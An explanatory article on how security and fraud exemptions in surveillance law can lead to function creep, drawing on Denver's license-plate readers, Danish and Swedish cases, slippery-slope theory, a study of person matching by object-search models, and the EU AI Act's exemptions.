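# Security and Fraud Exemptions and the Spread of AI Surveillance

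## What are security exemptions and function creep?

Many laws restrict how governments and companies may use cameras, biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or a fingerprint) and software that profiles behavior. These laws usually contain security exemptions, which lift or loosen a rule for uses that serve security, policing or fraud prevention. Critics of these exemptions worry about function creep, in which a system adopted for one purpose gradually comes to serve others.

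In May 2024, for example, Denver, Colorado, began installing 111 license-plate readers from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. These cameras record the plate of every passing vehicle with the time and place. Denver had counted more than 12,000 auto thefts in 2023, and it took the cameras on a 12-month trial to see whether they would reduce thefts, according to The Denver Gazette's *As Flock camera network grows, so do privacy and data concerns*. Police soon used them for other work. In 2025 they used the readers in 16 homicide investigations, more than 40 percent of the year's total, and in 32 investigations of non-fatal shootings, Colorado Politics (2026) reported.

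Denver also let police departments around the country search its camera records through a Flock setting, which required each searcher to enter a reason. This did not change where the cameras were or what they photographed. Colorado Newsline (2025) obtained the logs and found more than 1,400 immigration-related searches between June 2024 and April 2025, some of them by departments in Dallas and in Jacksonville, Florida. Denver's police pointed out that an officer who types "ICE", the acronym of the federal immigration agency, may be investigating a crime, and it remains unknown whether any search led to immigration enforcement. Denver switched off the national setting in April 2025.

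### Three legal forms of exemption

The broadest form of exemption excludes an activity from a law's scope. The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply when police process data to investigate crimes, and a separate directive covers that work. Where no other law covers the excluded activity, people lack the rights and the regulator lacks the powers that the first law would have given them.

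An exception to a ban is narrower than a full exemption from a law. It permits a banned practice only in listed circumstances. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans police from using live face recognition in public places but allows it in the search for a missing person. The law still governs the permitted use, usually through conditions such as prior approval by a judge. Anyone who wants to widen the use has to amend the list or interpret it more broadly.

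In the last form, the activity is already lawful, and the lawmaker makes it easier by attaching a lighter duty to a listed use or naming that use as a permitted purpose. The GDPR's preamble, for instance, describes processing strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a "legitimate interest", one of the grounds on which a company may handle personal data without consent. The company must still weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. This form attracts the least notice of the three because it doesn't exempt anyone from a ban.

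### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is the data protection rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides the GDPR's version into two duties. Purpose specification requires an organization to name its purposes before it collects data. Compatible use requires it to keep to those purposes, or to ones close enough to them, unless it has a further legal basis such as the person's consent.

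In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz introduces function creep with the case of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds. An employer can also use the entry records to track attendance, or add software that checks whether workers wear face masks. Under purpose limitation, the employer would have to show that tracking attendance is compatible with controlling access. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about this, and Kornweitz observes that it is often unclear what makes a purpose incompatible and who decides. He adds that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the rule in the name of national security, which lets them draw on data from other bodies such as immigration services. A security exemption can therefore remove the rule that would otherwise stop a system from changing its purpose.

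### How the systems work

Face matching software locates the face in an image, crops and straightens it, and runs it through a neural network that converts it into a template, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. To compare templates *a* and *b*, the software calculates a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which rises as they become more alike. The operator chooses a threshold, and a score above it counts as a match. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer of the people it should find but raises more false alarms.

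Operators use this comparison in two ways. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be, as when an airport gate compares a traveler's face with the photo in their passport. Identification is a one-to-many search of a database or watchlist (the set of faces or license plates that a system looks for) to find out who a person is. For example, a police camera outside a station might compare every passer-by with 1,000 wanted people. Identification is real-time if the system matches faces as people pass, and retrospective if officers later run stored footage through the software.

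The more comparisons the software makes, the more false matches it produces. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. At the passport gate, an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. At the station, the software makes 1,000 comparisons for each passer-by, so each has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrongly matched, and a crowd of 50,000 would set off about 50 false alarms. Doubling the watchlist roughly doubles that number. Yet both uses need only an image, a template and a score, so an operator who has kept the images from a verification system can search them for identification without installing new cameras.

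Denver's license-plate readers take one photo of the plate and one of the vehicle and attach a map location, according to The Denver Gazette. Flock's software also records the vehicle's make, color and body type, and distinguishing marks such as dents, roof racks and window stickers. The system compares the plate with a list of wanted plates, refreshed about every six hours, and alerts a patrol car about 16 seconds after a listed vehicle enters the intersection. Denver requires a person at its 911 center to confirm that the plate is still wanted before officers act. A 2020 case in neighboring Aurora shows the danger of skipping such a check. Police there held a woman and four children at gunpoint over an alert for a stolen motorcycle from Montana, and the city later paid $1.9 million to settle.

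Most of the records a reader stores are of vehicles that aren't on the hot list. In one month of 2025, Denver photographed more than 2 million vehicles and got 175,916 hits, so over nine in ten records matched nothing. Flock keeps those records too, for 30 days, or longer if police flag them for an investigation. A rule on how long collected data may be kept is called a retention limit. Until the records are deleted, officers can search them for a vehicle that nobody suspected when it drove past. The out-of-state departments were searching these records.

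Behavioral analytics is software that infers identity, intent or risk from how people move, type, spend or file claims. A bank's program may build a profile of a customer's usual payments and typing rhythm, then score each new transaction by how far it departs from that profile. A benefits agency may score claims by how closely they resemble past claims that investigators found fraudulent. A high score leads to a blocked payment or a visit from an inspector. The weakness of these systems is the proxy that developers choose for what they want to measure. Kornweitz recounts a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure their need for it. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. Fraud models that learn from past investigations have a similar problem,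 since their data leaves out fraud that nobody investigated.

### What counts as function creep

Function creep is a gradual, contestable change in what a data system is for, beyond the purpose that justified it. Scholars had used the phrase for years without analyzing it before the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

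Each part of Koops's definition excludes something. The change must occur in a data-processing system, so a police squad that merely takes on extra duties does not qualify. "Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, which excludes malfunctions and abuse by a single employee. "Transformative" excludes simple growth, such as adding twenty more cameras to look for stolen cars in Denver. "Imperceptibly" excludes a change that its sponsors openly present as a change of kind. "Contestable" excludes changes that nobody has reason to dispute, though people may still debate a contestable change and decide to accept it. For Koops, function creep differs from innovation because the change goes unacknowledged. It causes concern partly because those responsible have not recognized the change as transformative, so the discussion it needs has not taken place.

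By this test, Denver's homicide investigations are a poor example. The city bought cameras to catch car thieves and then also used them to investigate murders, which widened their purpose, but few residents objected to that. The immigration searches fit much better, at least to the extent that they served civil enforcement. A software setting made them possible, and the public learned how many there were only after a news outlet obtained the logs.

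Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception. He argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is how these systems normally operate, and calling it an exception implies a control over technology that nobody has. He also points to harm that arises before any function changes. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the Assad government, although Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data. Kornweitz's objection is a good argument against assuming that creep is rare, but Koops's definition depends on whether anyone acknowledged the change, which is still worth asking about systems that change all the time. Kornweitz's question about who decides a system's proper activity is a stronger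 challenge, because the definition leaves it open.

### Legislated extension and rule-breaking

A legislated extension is a new use of an existing system that a lawmaker has openly approved. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes how American prescription drug databases began as tools for doctors and other prescribers before state laws expressly opened them to police, and calls this function creep. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) takes Koops's concept of function creep to mean only expansion "without an explicit decision". This narrower reading is more useful in practice because it separates expansions that voters and courts can hold a legislature accountable for from those where there may be no decision to challenge.

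A security exemption can turn into function creep. Denmark set up a police DNA database in 2000 for people charged with a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, trace how its use expanded. Police on the island of Bornholm wanted to solve a wave of burglaries. The law forbade them to register burglars, but it allowed them to store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, and a new laboratory technique could extract a profile from a cigarette butt. They stored DNA traces from the burglaries, compared them with the blood of people later charged with burglary, and in early 2001 caught a man who eventually faced 44 counts. Other districts copied the method. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered everything else in the database combined. Parliament made burglars eligible for registration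 in 2005, after the practice had become routine.

Sweden shows why some scholars count legislation as function creep. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), Markus Naarttijärvi traces a 1970s law that allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden could not deport, usually three people a year at most. Official committees in the late 1980s refused to extend it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later ones in Madrid and London, the government extended it in 2007, citing the old law as proof that the new one was nothing unusual. Parliament voted openly on each step, but the way each was presented hid how far the powers had expanded overall. Although a single statute like this is a legislated extension, a series of them, each presented as continuity, comes close to what Koops describes.

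Plain rule-breaking is easier to recognize than function creep. A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking after using the Flock cameras of nearby Wichita to stalk his former wife. The purpose of the cameras had not changed. A case in Oxnard, California, is harder to classify. According to Fortune (2026), an audit there found that the vendor had enabled nationwide searches of the city's plate data without the police department's knowledge, although the department had allowed access only within California. The searches broke the city's own limit and also gave the system a new set of users.

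Surveillance that a government intends from the outset belongs in none of these categories. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) gives the example of Mexico, which made biometrics mandatory in 2012, citing bureaucratic inefficiency and personal safety.

### The directions of expansion

A system can expand in six directions, and a change in one often brings on a change in another.

- Purpose: the operator uses the system for a new end. Danish police went from homicide to burglary, and in Copenhagen on to hash dealing.
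- Users: new organizations gain access. Dallas police searched Denver's cameras, and under EU rules adopted in 2008 police forces can query one another's DNA databases.
- People covered: the system takes in people it used to leave out. The Danish database held about 400 people's profiles in January 2001 and more than 110,000 by 2017.
- Analysis: the operator extracts more from the data. After thieves took over $12 million in jewelry from a Denver store, detectives used the Flock system to trace their truck, which had no license plate.
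- Place: the same kind of system appears at new sites. Hospitals, shopping malls and homeowners' associations now run Flock cameras as well.
- Storage time: the operator keeps the data longer. Thirty days of plate records show a driver's recent trips, and a year of them would show the driver's habits.

Naarttijärvi uses a coarser scheme with three axes. Surveillance can expand in depth, by giving a fuller picture of a person, or in width, by exposing a larger group to it. The third axis is the safeguards, which lawmakers can weaken while the purpose stays the same. Sweden's 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. The security service found this hard to show, and in 2015 lawmakers replaced it with a standard of "significant risk" and set an even lower bar for people linked to a dangerous organization. Weakening safeguards in this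 way can widen the group of people covered without any announcement of a new use.

The scope of a surveillance system can also shrink in the same ways. Under a contract extension that ran to March 2026, Denver limited access to its Flock camera data to its own police and Colorado agencies that had signed an agreement with the city. Flock agreed to block searches related to immigration or reproductive health care and to pay $100,000 for any improper release of data, according to CBS News' *Denver extends contract for Flock cameras with new safeguards*. The city council then voted 7–6 to replace Flock with Axon, Denver7 reported. The proposed contract provided for 50 cameras, less than half the earlier number, and cut the retention limit from 30 days to 21. Denver7 noted that the contract opened the database only to Denver's own public safety staff.

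## Why might an exemption lead to wider surveillance?

Denver narrowed its system after a public dispute, but critics of security exemptions expect most systems to expand. Their argument has four premises.

1. The exemption permits installation. Without it, a rule would have kept the cameras or the database out, or made them harder to justify.
2. Installation makes a second use cheap, because the equipment, the data and the trained staff are already in place.
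3. Weak boundaries let the second use happen. Either no law forbids it or nobody enforces the law that does.
4. The new use becomes normal. Officials and the public come to see it as part of what the system is for, which makes a further use easier to propose.

Any of these four premises can fail. If a city would have bought the cameras anyway, the exemption did not cause what followed, and strict boundaries may prevent a cheap second use from starting. Even if each premise held in seven cases out of ten, given the ones before it, all four would hold in only about one case in four. The argument can therefore be right that exemptions create a risk of wider surveillance, even if most exemptions never lead to it.

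### A cost example

In a hypothetical example, a city wants 100 license-plate readers to find stolen cars, a use that a security exemption permits. The cameras cost $500,000 and the city values the result at $600,000, so it buys them. The local school district would also like to use the cameras to check whether families live where they claim to. It values these checks at $40,000, and the extra software and staff time would cost $10,000. Nobody would spend $510,000 to build the network for the school checks alone, but once the cameras are up, the checks bring a net gain of $30,000.

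Let *F* be the cost of installing a surveillance system, *c* the added cost of a second use, and *v* the value of that use to the operator. Without an existing system, the second use is worthwhile only if *v* > *F* + *c*. With one, it is worthwhile if *v* > *c*. If *F* is $500,000 and *c* is $10,000, uses worth between $10,000 and $510,000 are worthwhile only when a system is already installed. Uses worth more than $510,000 would justify installing cameras anyway.

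A legal limit adds an expected penalty to the cost of the second use. If the penalty is *P* and an auditor has a probability *q* of noticing the violation, the second use pays only if *v* > *c* + *qP*, so even a large penalty has little effect if nobody checks the records. A fine of $200,000 with a 10 percent chance of detection adds $20,000 to the expected cost, and the school checks still go ahead. With a 20 percent chance it adds $40,000, and they stop.

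The calculation leaves out the some privacy that families lose when the district looks up their movements. A second use can therefore be worthwhile for the operator and still do more harm than good.

### When a first step makes the next one likelier

The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) worked through a similar case in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He says a slippery slope occurs when decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will make decision B, which you oppose. Opponents of such arguments often reply that one can draw a clear line between A and B, but Volokh thinks this misses the point because the people who later decide on B may not want to draw it there.

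In his example, A is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps, with the tapes erased daily and no face recognition. B adds face recognition and a permanent archive. Twenty percent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 percent want A but not B, and 60 percent want B and would accept A. In each of the last two groups, 30 percent of voters think cameras cost too much. A proposal to go straight to B fails with 42 percent of the vote, while A passes with 56 percent. A few years later, the city has already paid for the cameras, so cost is no longer an objection and B passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted A but not B have helped bring about the result they liked least.

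This happens only if a swing group of voters would rather have no cameras at all but, once the money is spent, wants the fullest use of them. In Volokh's example this group is 18 percent of voters. If instead 30 percent want no cameras, 40 percent want cameras only and 30 percent want everything, the middle group can vote with one side to install the cameras and with the other to stop there. So it matters whether opponents of a wider use object to it in principle or only to its price.

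Other mechanisms Volokh describes do not require any change in cost. Many people treat a law as evidence that the practice it allows is acceptable. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger where voters have no firm views, trust the lawmakers and find the subject complicated, and these conditions seem to apply to data sharing between police databases. People may also draw a broader lesson from a law than lawmakers intended. They could take red-light cameras to show only that the state may photograph offenders, or that it may record everyone in public. And voters with limited time tend to ignore small changes, even when the changes add up.

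Volokh called several of these ideas unproven conjectures and wrote that the analysis "cries out for empirical research". He also described ways to block the slippery slope. A constitutional right can rule out B, or a government can deliberately buy cameras that are incompatible with the technology B needs. In the cost example, the right raises the legal cost of the second use and the incompatible cameras raise *c*.

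### How installed systems gain new uses

Software updates bring *c* close to zero. In June 2025 Flock Safety (2025) announced that a free, optional cloud update could turn every plate reader it had installed into a video camera. It also let police search video for people by description, such as a man in a blue hoodie with a backpack, and set alerts for a match. People search worked on video feeds but not on plate-reader feeds, and the announcement did not specify which rule would apply to a reader upgraded to video. An older Flock product, Wing, added vehicle search to ordinary internet-connected cameras that police already owned, according to Security World's *Software transforms existing IP cameras into cameras that can see*. A free update may also avoid the budget vote at which a city council would normally discuss a new purchase.

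Data sharing can begin without a decision by the agency that owns the data. Mountain View, California, required other police agencies in the state to get authorization before searching its license plate data. But Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) reported that a "statewide lookup" setting had been enabled on all the city's cameras for 17 months when officers found it. The Mountain View Police Department said that Flock had also turned on a nationwide setting without the department's permission or knowledge, and that federal agencies had used it to search one camera's data.

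The University of Washington Center for Human Rights identified at least ten police departments in Washington State whose networks the US Border Patrol had apparently been able to search without the departments' explicit authorization. Flock rejected this account, telling FOX 13 Seattle that there was no "back door" and that customers had complete control over sharing (*UW report states federal immigration agencies accessing WA police cams*). Many departments did choose to share, so defaults explain only part of the sharing. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that 75 percent of its police customers had enrolled in its national search tool, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group.

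Vague purpose categories weaken the boundaries further. The EFF, a digital rights group, analyzed millions of searches of Flock data and found that police at Buford City Schools in Georgia, a district of about 6,000 students, had run more than 375 searches to check where families lived. These made up over half of the district's searches between January 2025 and March 2026. The district defended the checks as a way to deal with "residency fraud", and in Ohio the Delhi Township police pointed out that a false statement of residency may be a felony. Both answers are reasonable on their own terms, so a rule that allows searches for fraud or crime gives a supervisor little ground to refuse a school enrollment check.

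The reasons officers enter for Flock searches are poor evidence of whether the searches were proper. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six surveillance and targeting systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies* and concluded that vague entries make audits of Flock searches ineffective. But some entries make a legitimate search look improper. The police chief of Davidson, North Carolina, told EFF that a search logged as "Employment Background" concerned a possible breach of a protective order that came up during a background check.

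Vendors have reasons to encourage new uses, since a system that does more is easier to sell and renew. Volokh describes a related political effect, in which a new program creates companies and agency staff with a stake in its growth. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), the company's chief executive wrote that elected officials and local agencies, not a private company, should determine how police use the tools. Agencies do make that choice, but from functions and default settings that the company sets.

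The same commercial interest can favor restraint when customers object. More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras in the first months of 2026, according to a tracker kept by the campaign group DeFlock and cited in Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reported that in August Flock made misuse detection mandatory and cut its default retention period from 30 days to one week in some places.

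Rules loosened after an attack may be harder to tighten, because later debates start from the looser rule. Volokh's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress debated after September 11, 2001. Supporters of its internet tracking powers relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that let police collect, without a warrant, the phone numbers a person dials. Opponents replied that web addresses reveal more than phone numbers, but few people questioned the ruling itself. The Court had reasoned partly that customers knew the phone company recorded their calls, because they saw long-distance numbers on their bills. Volokh argues that this reason did not apply to the internet and that people debating the Act had largely forgotten it.

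Sania and colleagues found that a security crisis had preceded several of the six systems they studied, including Flock's network and the police platform that China uses in Xinjiang. Sweden's law on preventive wiretapping, passed in 2007 and loosened in 2015, also fits this pattern. Such rules can tighten, as they did in Denver. But Denver could switch to another vendor and write tighter rules into the new contract, while a national security law stays in force until a legislature has a majority to change it.

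### Models that recognize people without training for it

A system sometimes has the ability needed for a second use before anyone decides to add that ability. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) studied generic instance search, software that takes an image of an object and finds its other appearances in footage. Police could use it to trace a particular car or bag through hours of CCTV. The software cuts each object out of the frame and converts it into a list of numbers, much like a face template. Training makes the lists for images of the same object more similar and the lists for different objects less similar.

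The researchers asked whether such a model would learn to tell people apart if its training images contained no people. They built two training sets from a public collection of labeled videos, each with about 93,000 images of about 3,300 objects. One set included 1,792 people and the other had none. They then gave each trained model a picture of a person and had it search for others of the same person. They scored the results by mean average precision, which reaches 100 percent when every correct image ranks above every wrong one.

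A version of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, scored 88.7 percent after training on images that included people and 86.8 percent after training on images without them. EVA-02, the best of the four model types, reached 87.2 percent without people. The CLIP result needs some care because the model had already learned from a huge number of web images, many showing people, and scored 68.3 percent before the researchers trained it. A copy they trained from scratch on the set without people scored 78.4 percent, which is better evidence that the ability comes from learning to tell objects apart.

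The scores fell sharply on footage closer to real surveillance. On two standard collections of low-resolution images, CUHK03 and Market-1501, the pretrained CLIP model that had trained without people scored 33.8 and 23.5 percent. It relied largely on clothing, and still scored 25.6 percent on CUHK03 when the researchers showed it only upper clothing. A system like this might help follow someone through a station in one afternoon, but it would probably lose them if they changed clothes.

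Nguyen and colleagues tried two safeguards. Index exclusion detects people in the footage and leaves them out of the searchable database. Confusion loss changes the training, by adding a penalty whenever the model represents two images of people as too similar:

*L* = *L*<sub>search</sub> + *λ* · (1/*γ*) · log(1 + Σ e<sup>*γ*(*s* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *L*<sub>search</sub> is the ordinary training objective and *s* is the similarity between two images of people. The sum covers pairs whose similarity exceeds a margin *m*. *λ* sets the weight of the penalty, and *γ* sets how strongly the penalty concentrates on the most similar pairs. This method needs pictures of people, so the researchers had to put them back into the training data. The scores on the original video collection were as follows.

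| Safeguard | Search for people | Search for other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Index exclusion | 4.4% | 89.0% |
| Confusion loss | 10.6% | 82.8% |
| Both | 1.7% | 82.0% |

The safeguards have gaps. On CUHK03, confusion loss cut the score for whole-body images to 0.6 percent, but searching with only the middle of the body raised it to 6.1 percent, and searching with a bag gave 4.1 percent. Index exclusion depends on software correctly detecting people. Other studies have found that such software performs unevenly across skin tones and ages, so some groups might get less protection. An operator who wanted to search for people could also remove the filter, because the model itself can still match them.

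The study supports the premise that an installed system is cheap to put to a second use, and suggests that an agency could acquire the means to follow people while buying a tool to find cars. It offers less evidence on whether agencies would do so, because the researchers tested models and did not study a police force using one. Nguyen and colleagues call the result function creep, but on Koops's definition a system's purpose has to change, and an unused ability does not change it. Nguyen and colleagues also make a more worrying legal argument, that matching people by clothes and body shape probably falls outside the EU's definition of biometric data, in which case the rules on biometric identification might not apply.

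### The case against the argument

Reuse may be efficient. If a city already has cameras that can help find a missing person, buying a separate system for that purpose would waste money. Flock told Axios that its products aided about 1 million police investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people. The spread can also be democratic. In Volokh's camera example, 60 percent of voters wanted face recognition from the start but the price had prevented it, so the second vote gave the majority what it wanted. Volokh also warns against rejecting a useful measure only out of fear of what may follow. These objections are strong where lawmakers have openly voted for the new use, but they don't apply to Mountain View, where the sharing broke the city's own policy.

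Demand may explain the spread better than any exemption. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* reported that several cities that dropped Flock immediately bought equivalent plate readers from Axon. Falling prices would also drive the spread. If the cameras in the invented example cost $20,000 instead of $500,000, the school checks would pay for their own network, and it would hardly matter that the police had installed one first.

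The American plate-reader cases have a further weakness as evidence about exemptions. EFF blames the spread of searches on the lack of any warrant requirement. If police did not need a warrant, they did not need an exemption either, so these cases mainly show how systems gain new uses once installed.

Sania and colleagues describe how Moscow introduced Sfera, a system that lets metro passengers pay by face, as a modernization of ticketing. By 2022, police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after the system identified them. The city did not justify the installation on security grounds, so the first premise fails here. The exemption came in at a later stage, since Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement agencies from its restrictions. An exemption may therefore widen surveillance by letting these agencies use data collected for an ordinary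 purpose, even if the exemption had nothing to do with the original installation.

Finally, the well-known cases are a biased sample. Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents involving plate readers, including stalking and wrongful stops. Such a list can show that a type of abuse occurs, but not how often, because it leaves out the agencies where nothing went wrong and the systems whose limits held. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation, which probably favors controversial ones, and they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that restrain those practices for later work. EFF complains that police departments, for their part, defend the technology with cherry-picked successes.

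### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would compare places that adopt the same exemption at different times and have similar crime rates, budgets and technology prices. If the exemption matters, second uses should rise more after a place adopts it than they do in places that have not yet adopted it. If cheap technology is the cause, second uses should rise everywhere as prices fall. If demand is the cause, agencies without the exemption should find other ways to carry out the same surveillance, such as buying a system built for it. Whether the public approved is a separate question. Council minutes and legislative records could answer it by showing whether a vote on the new use took place before it began.

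To avoid the bias toward scandals, researchers would have to choose systems when they are installed and follow all of them, including the uneventful ones. Volokh suggested something similar when he called for case studies in which a slippery slope seemed likely but no slippage occurred. Random samples of search logs would also help if someone checked the stated reasons for the searches against case files.

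California offers a partial test of how much default settings matter. Flock Safety disabled its national search tool for all agencies in the state in March 2025 and blocked new sharing relationships with agencies elsewhere in June. Researchers could compare the change in outside searches of California data with the change in states where the settings stayed the same. A lasting fall in California would suggest that easy access had produced many of the searches. If outside agencies instead began asking California officers to search for them, their demand for the data would look like the stronger cause. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found a possible example of such requests in Washington State, where at least one police agency may have searched its network on behalf of federal agencies.

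## What does the EU AI Act exempt for security and fraud?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general law on artificial intelligence that sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which stay legal if providers and deployers meet certain duties. Providers, the companies that supply a system, must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers, the organizations that use the system, must put trained staff in charge of it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The Act places few or no duties on most other software.

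The EU AI Act contains security and fraud exemptions at every level. Some uses fall outside the Act entirely, some are exempt from a ban, and others are left off the high-risk list although similar uses are on it.

### National security and defense

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that someone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private companies as well as state agencies, so a contractor that runs face searches for an intelligence service has no duties under the Act. The main limit is the word "exclusively". Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Act applies to a system if police also use it against ordinary crime.

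### Live face recognition by police

Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban is narrow because a use must fit every part of that description. "Remote" means that people take no active part in the identification, typically because the camera is at a distance. "Real-time" means without significant delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short pause. A publicly accessible place may be privately owned. Law enforcement includes work that companies do on behalf of the police, but not their efforts to detect crime for themselves.

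Police may still use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

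Police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and that law can allow all or only some of them. Police must then assess how the system would affect fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. If an emergency makes that impossible, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and only for as long and over as wide an area as strictly necessary. They cannot arrest someone based on a match alone. They must report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

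Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas doubt that these conditions are as firm as they look. In Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), they point out that the 16 crimes have no common European definition, so the same deployment could be lawful in one country and illegal in another. They also consider "targeted" vague. Police trying to prevent an attack may not know whom they are looking for, and could target people who are not formal suspects. Police and judges can interpret "targeted" more broadly case by case, while the list of crimes is hard to lengthen without amending the Act.

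### Searches of stored footage

The rules are looser when police record footage and run face matching on it later. Article 26(10) treats this as a high-risk use and sets extra conditions for it.

| | Live identification | Search of stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Crimes covered | 16 listed kinds | Any crime |
| Approval | Before use; in an emergency, police must request it within 24 hours | Before use or requested within 48 hours, with no need for an emergency |
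| Exception to approval | None | First identification of a potential suspect |

The Act forbids police from running untargeted searches of stored images with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. As with live matching, police cannot make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the software's output. They must record each search in the police file and send yearly reports to the regulators. Member states may pass stricter laws.

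The exception for a first identification could cover a large share of searches, because police often want face matching to put a name to an unknown face. In examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), police need no approval to compare an attacker's face from CCTV footage of a stabbing with their databases, but they do need it to search footage from nearby transport hubs for someone they already know committed an armed robbery.

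The line between these cases is less clear elsewhere in the draft. The Commission also counts some searches of public or private camera systems, using a face from CCTV or social media, as initial identification. On that reading, police could search many cameras without approval if they described the search as an initial identification. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and the final version may be narrower.

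Giannini and Tas question whether searches of stored footage should face lighter rules than live ones. Software that works on recordings has more data and more time than a live system, and people may hesitate to attend a protest if police could identify them months later. Police can only search as far back as the camera operator keeps its footage, so retention limits matter more for these searches than for live ones.

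### What stays off the high-risk list

Remote biometric identification is high-risk whoever uses it, but Annex III leaves out systems used solely for verification. Lawmakers reasoned that such checks are likely to have only a minor effect on people's rights, because they do not process the faces of a crowd of people who are not taking part in the check.

Annex III also lists as high-risk software that judges whether a person is creditworthy, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". It has no such exception for public benefits. Software that an agency uses to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them is high-risk, so the duties apply even when the agency cuts someone's benefit over suspected fraud.

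Other systems are not on the biometric list because they do not process biometric data. According to the Commission's draft, this applies to license-plate readers that police use to locate a car. It also applies to software that follows a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing color and body outline. Nguyen and colleagues had warned that searches of this kind might escape EU rules on biometric identification, and the draft largely confirms this for the AI Act.

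A separate ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, and even there Article 5(1)(f) allows it for medical or safety reasons. An employer could probably use software to detect that a crane operator is panicking, but not that a cashier is bored. All emotion recognition that isn't banned, including in other settings such as police interviews, counts as high-risk. The Commission's draft covers systems that infer emotions from a person's face, posture or way of typing, but not those that analyze only the content of a text.

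Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the purpose its provider states, which leaves room for function creep. Under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share technical documents and known weaknesses, unless it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This limits reuse only if a regulator learns that the purpose has changed.

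Outsiders will have trouble monitoring how police and migration authorities use AI. The Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems, but Article 49(4) puts police and migration systems in a section that only the Commission and national supervisors can see. Even there, police register less information than other deployers. Journalists discovered the immigration searches of Denver's cameras because they could obtain the logs. A European journalist could not use the database to find out whether a given police force even had such a system.

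### One product, five uses

Suppose that a vendor sells the same face-matching program to five customers. The table gives their duties once every part of the Act applies.

| Customer and use | Status under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Airport: compares a traveler with the photo in their passport | Verification, not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Police: look for a suspect | Live: banned outside the three exceptions. Stored: high-risk | Live: national law, impact assessment, registration, approval of each use. Stored: approval unless it is a first identification, police records, yearly reports |
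| Shop: ceiling cameras compare customers with a list of suspected thieves | High-risk; the police ban does not apply | Trained oversight, logs, incident reports, informing the people affected |
| Bank: checks a customer's face at login to prevent fraud | Verification, not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Intelligence service: looks for a suspected spy | Outside the Act | None |

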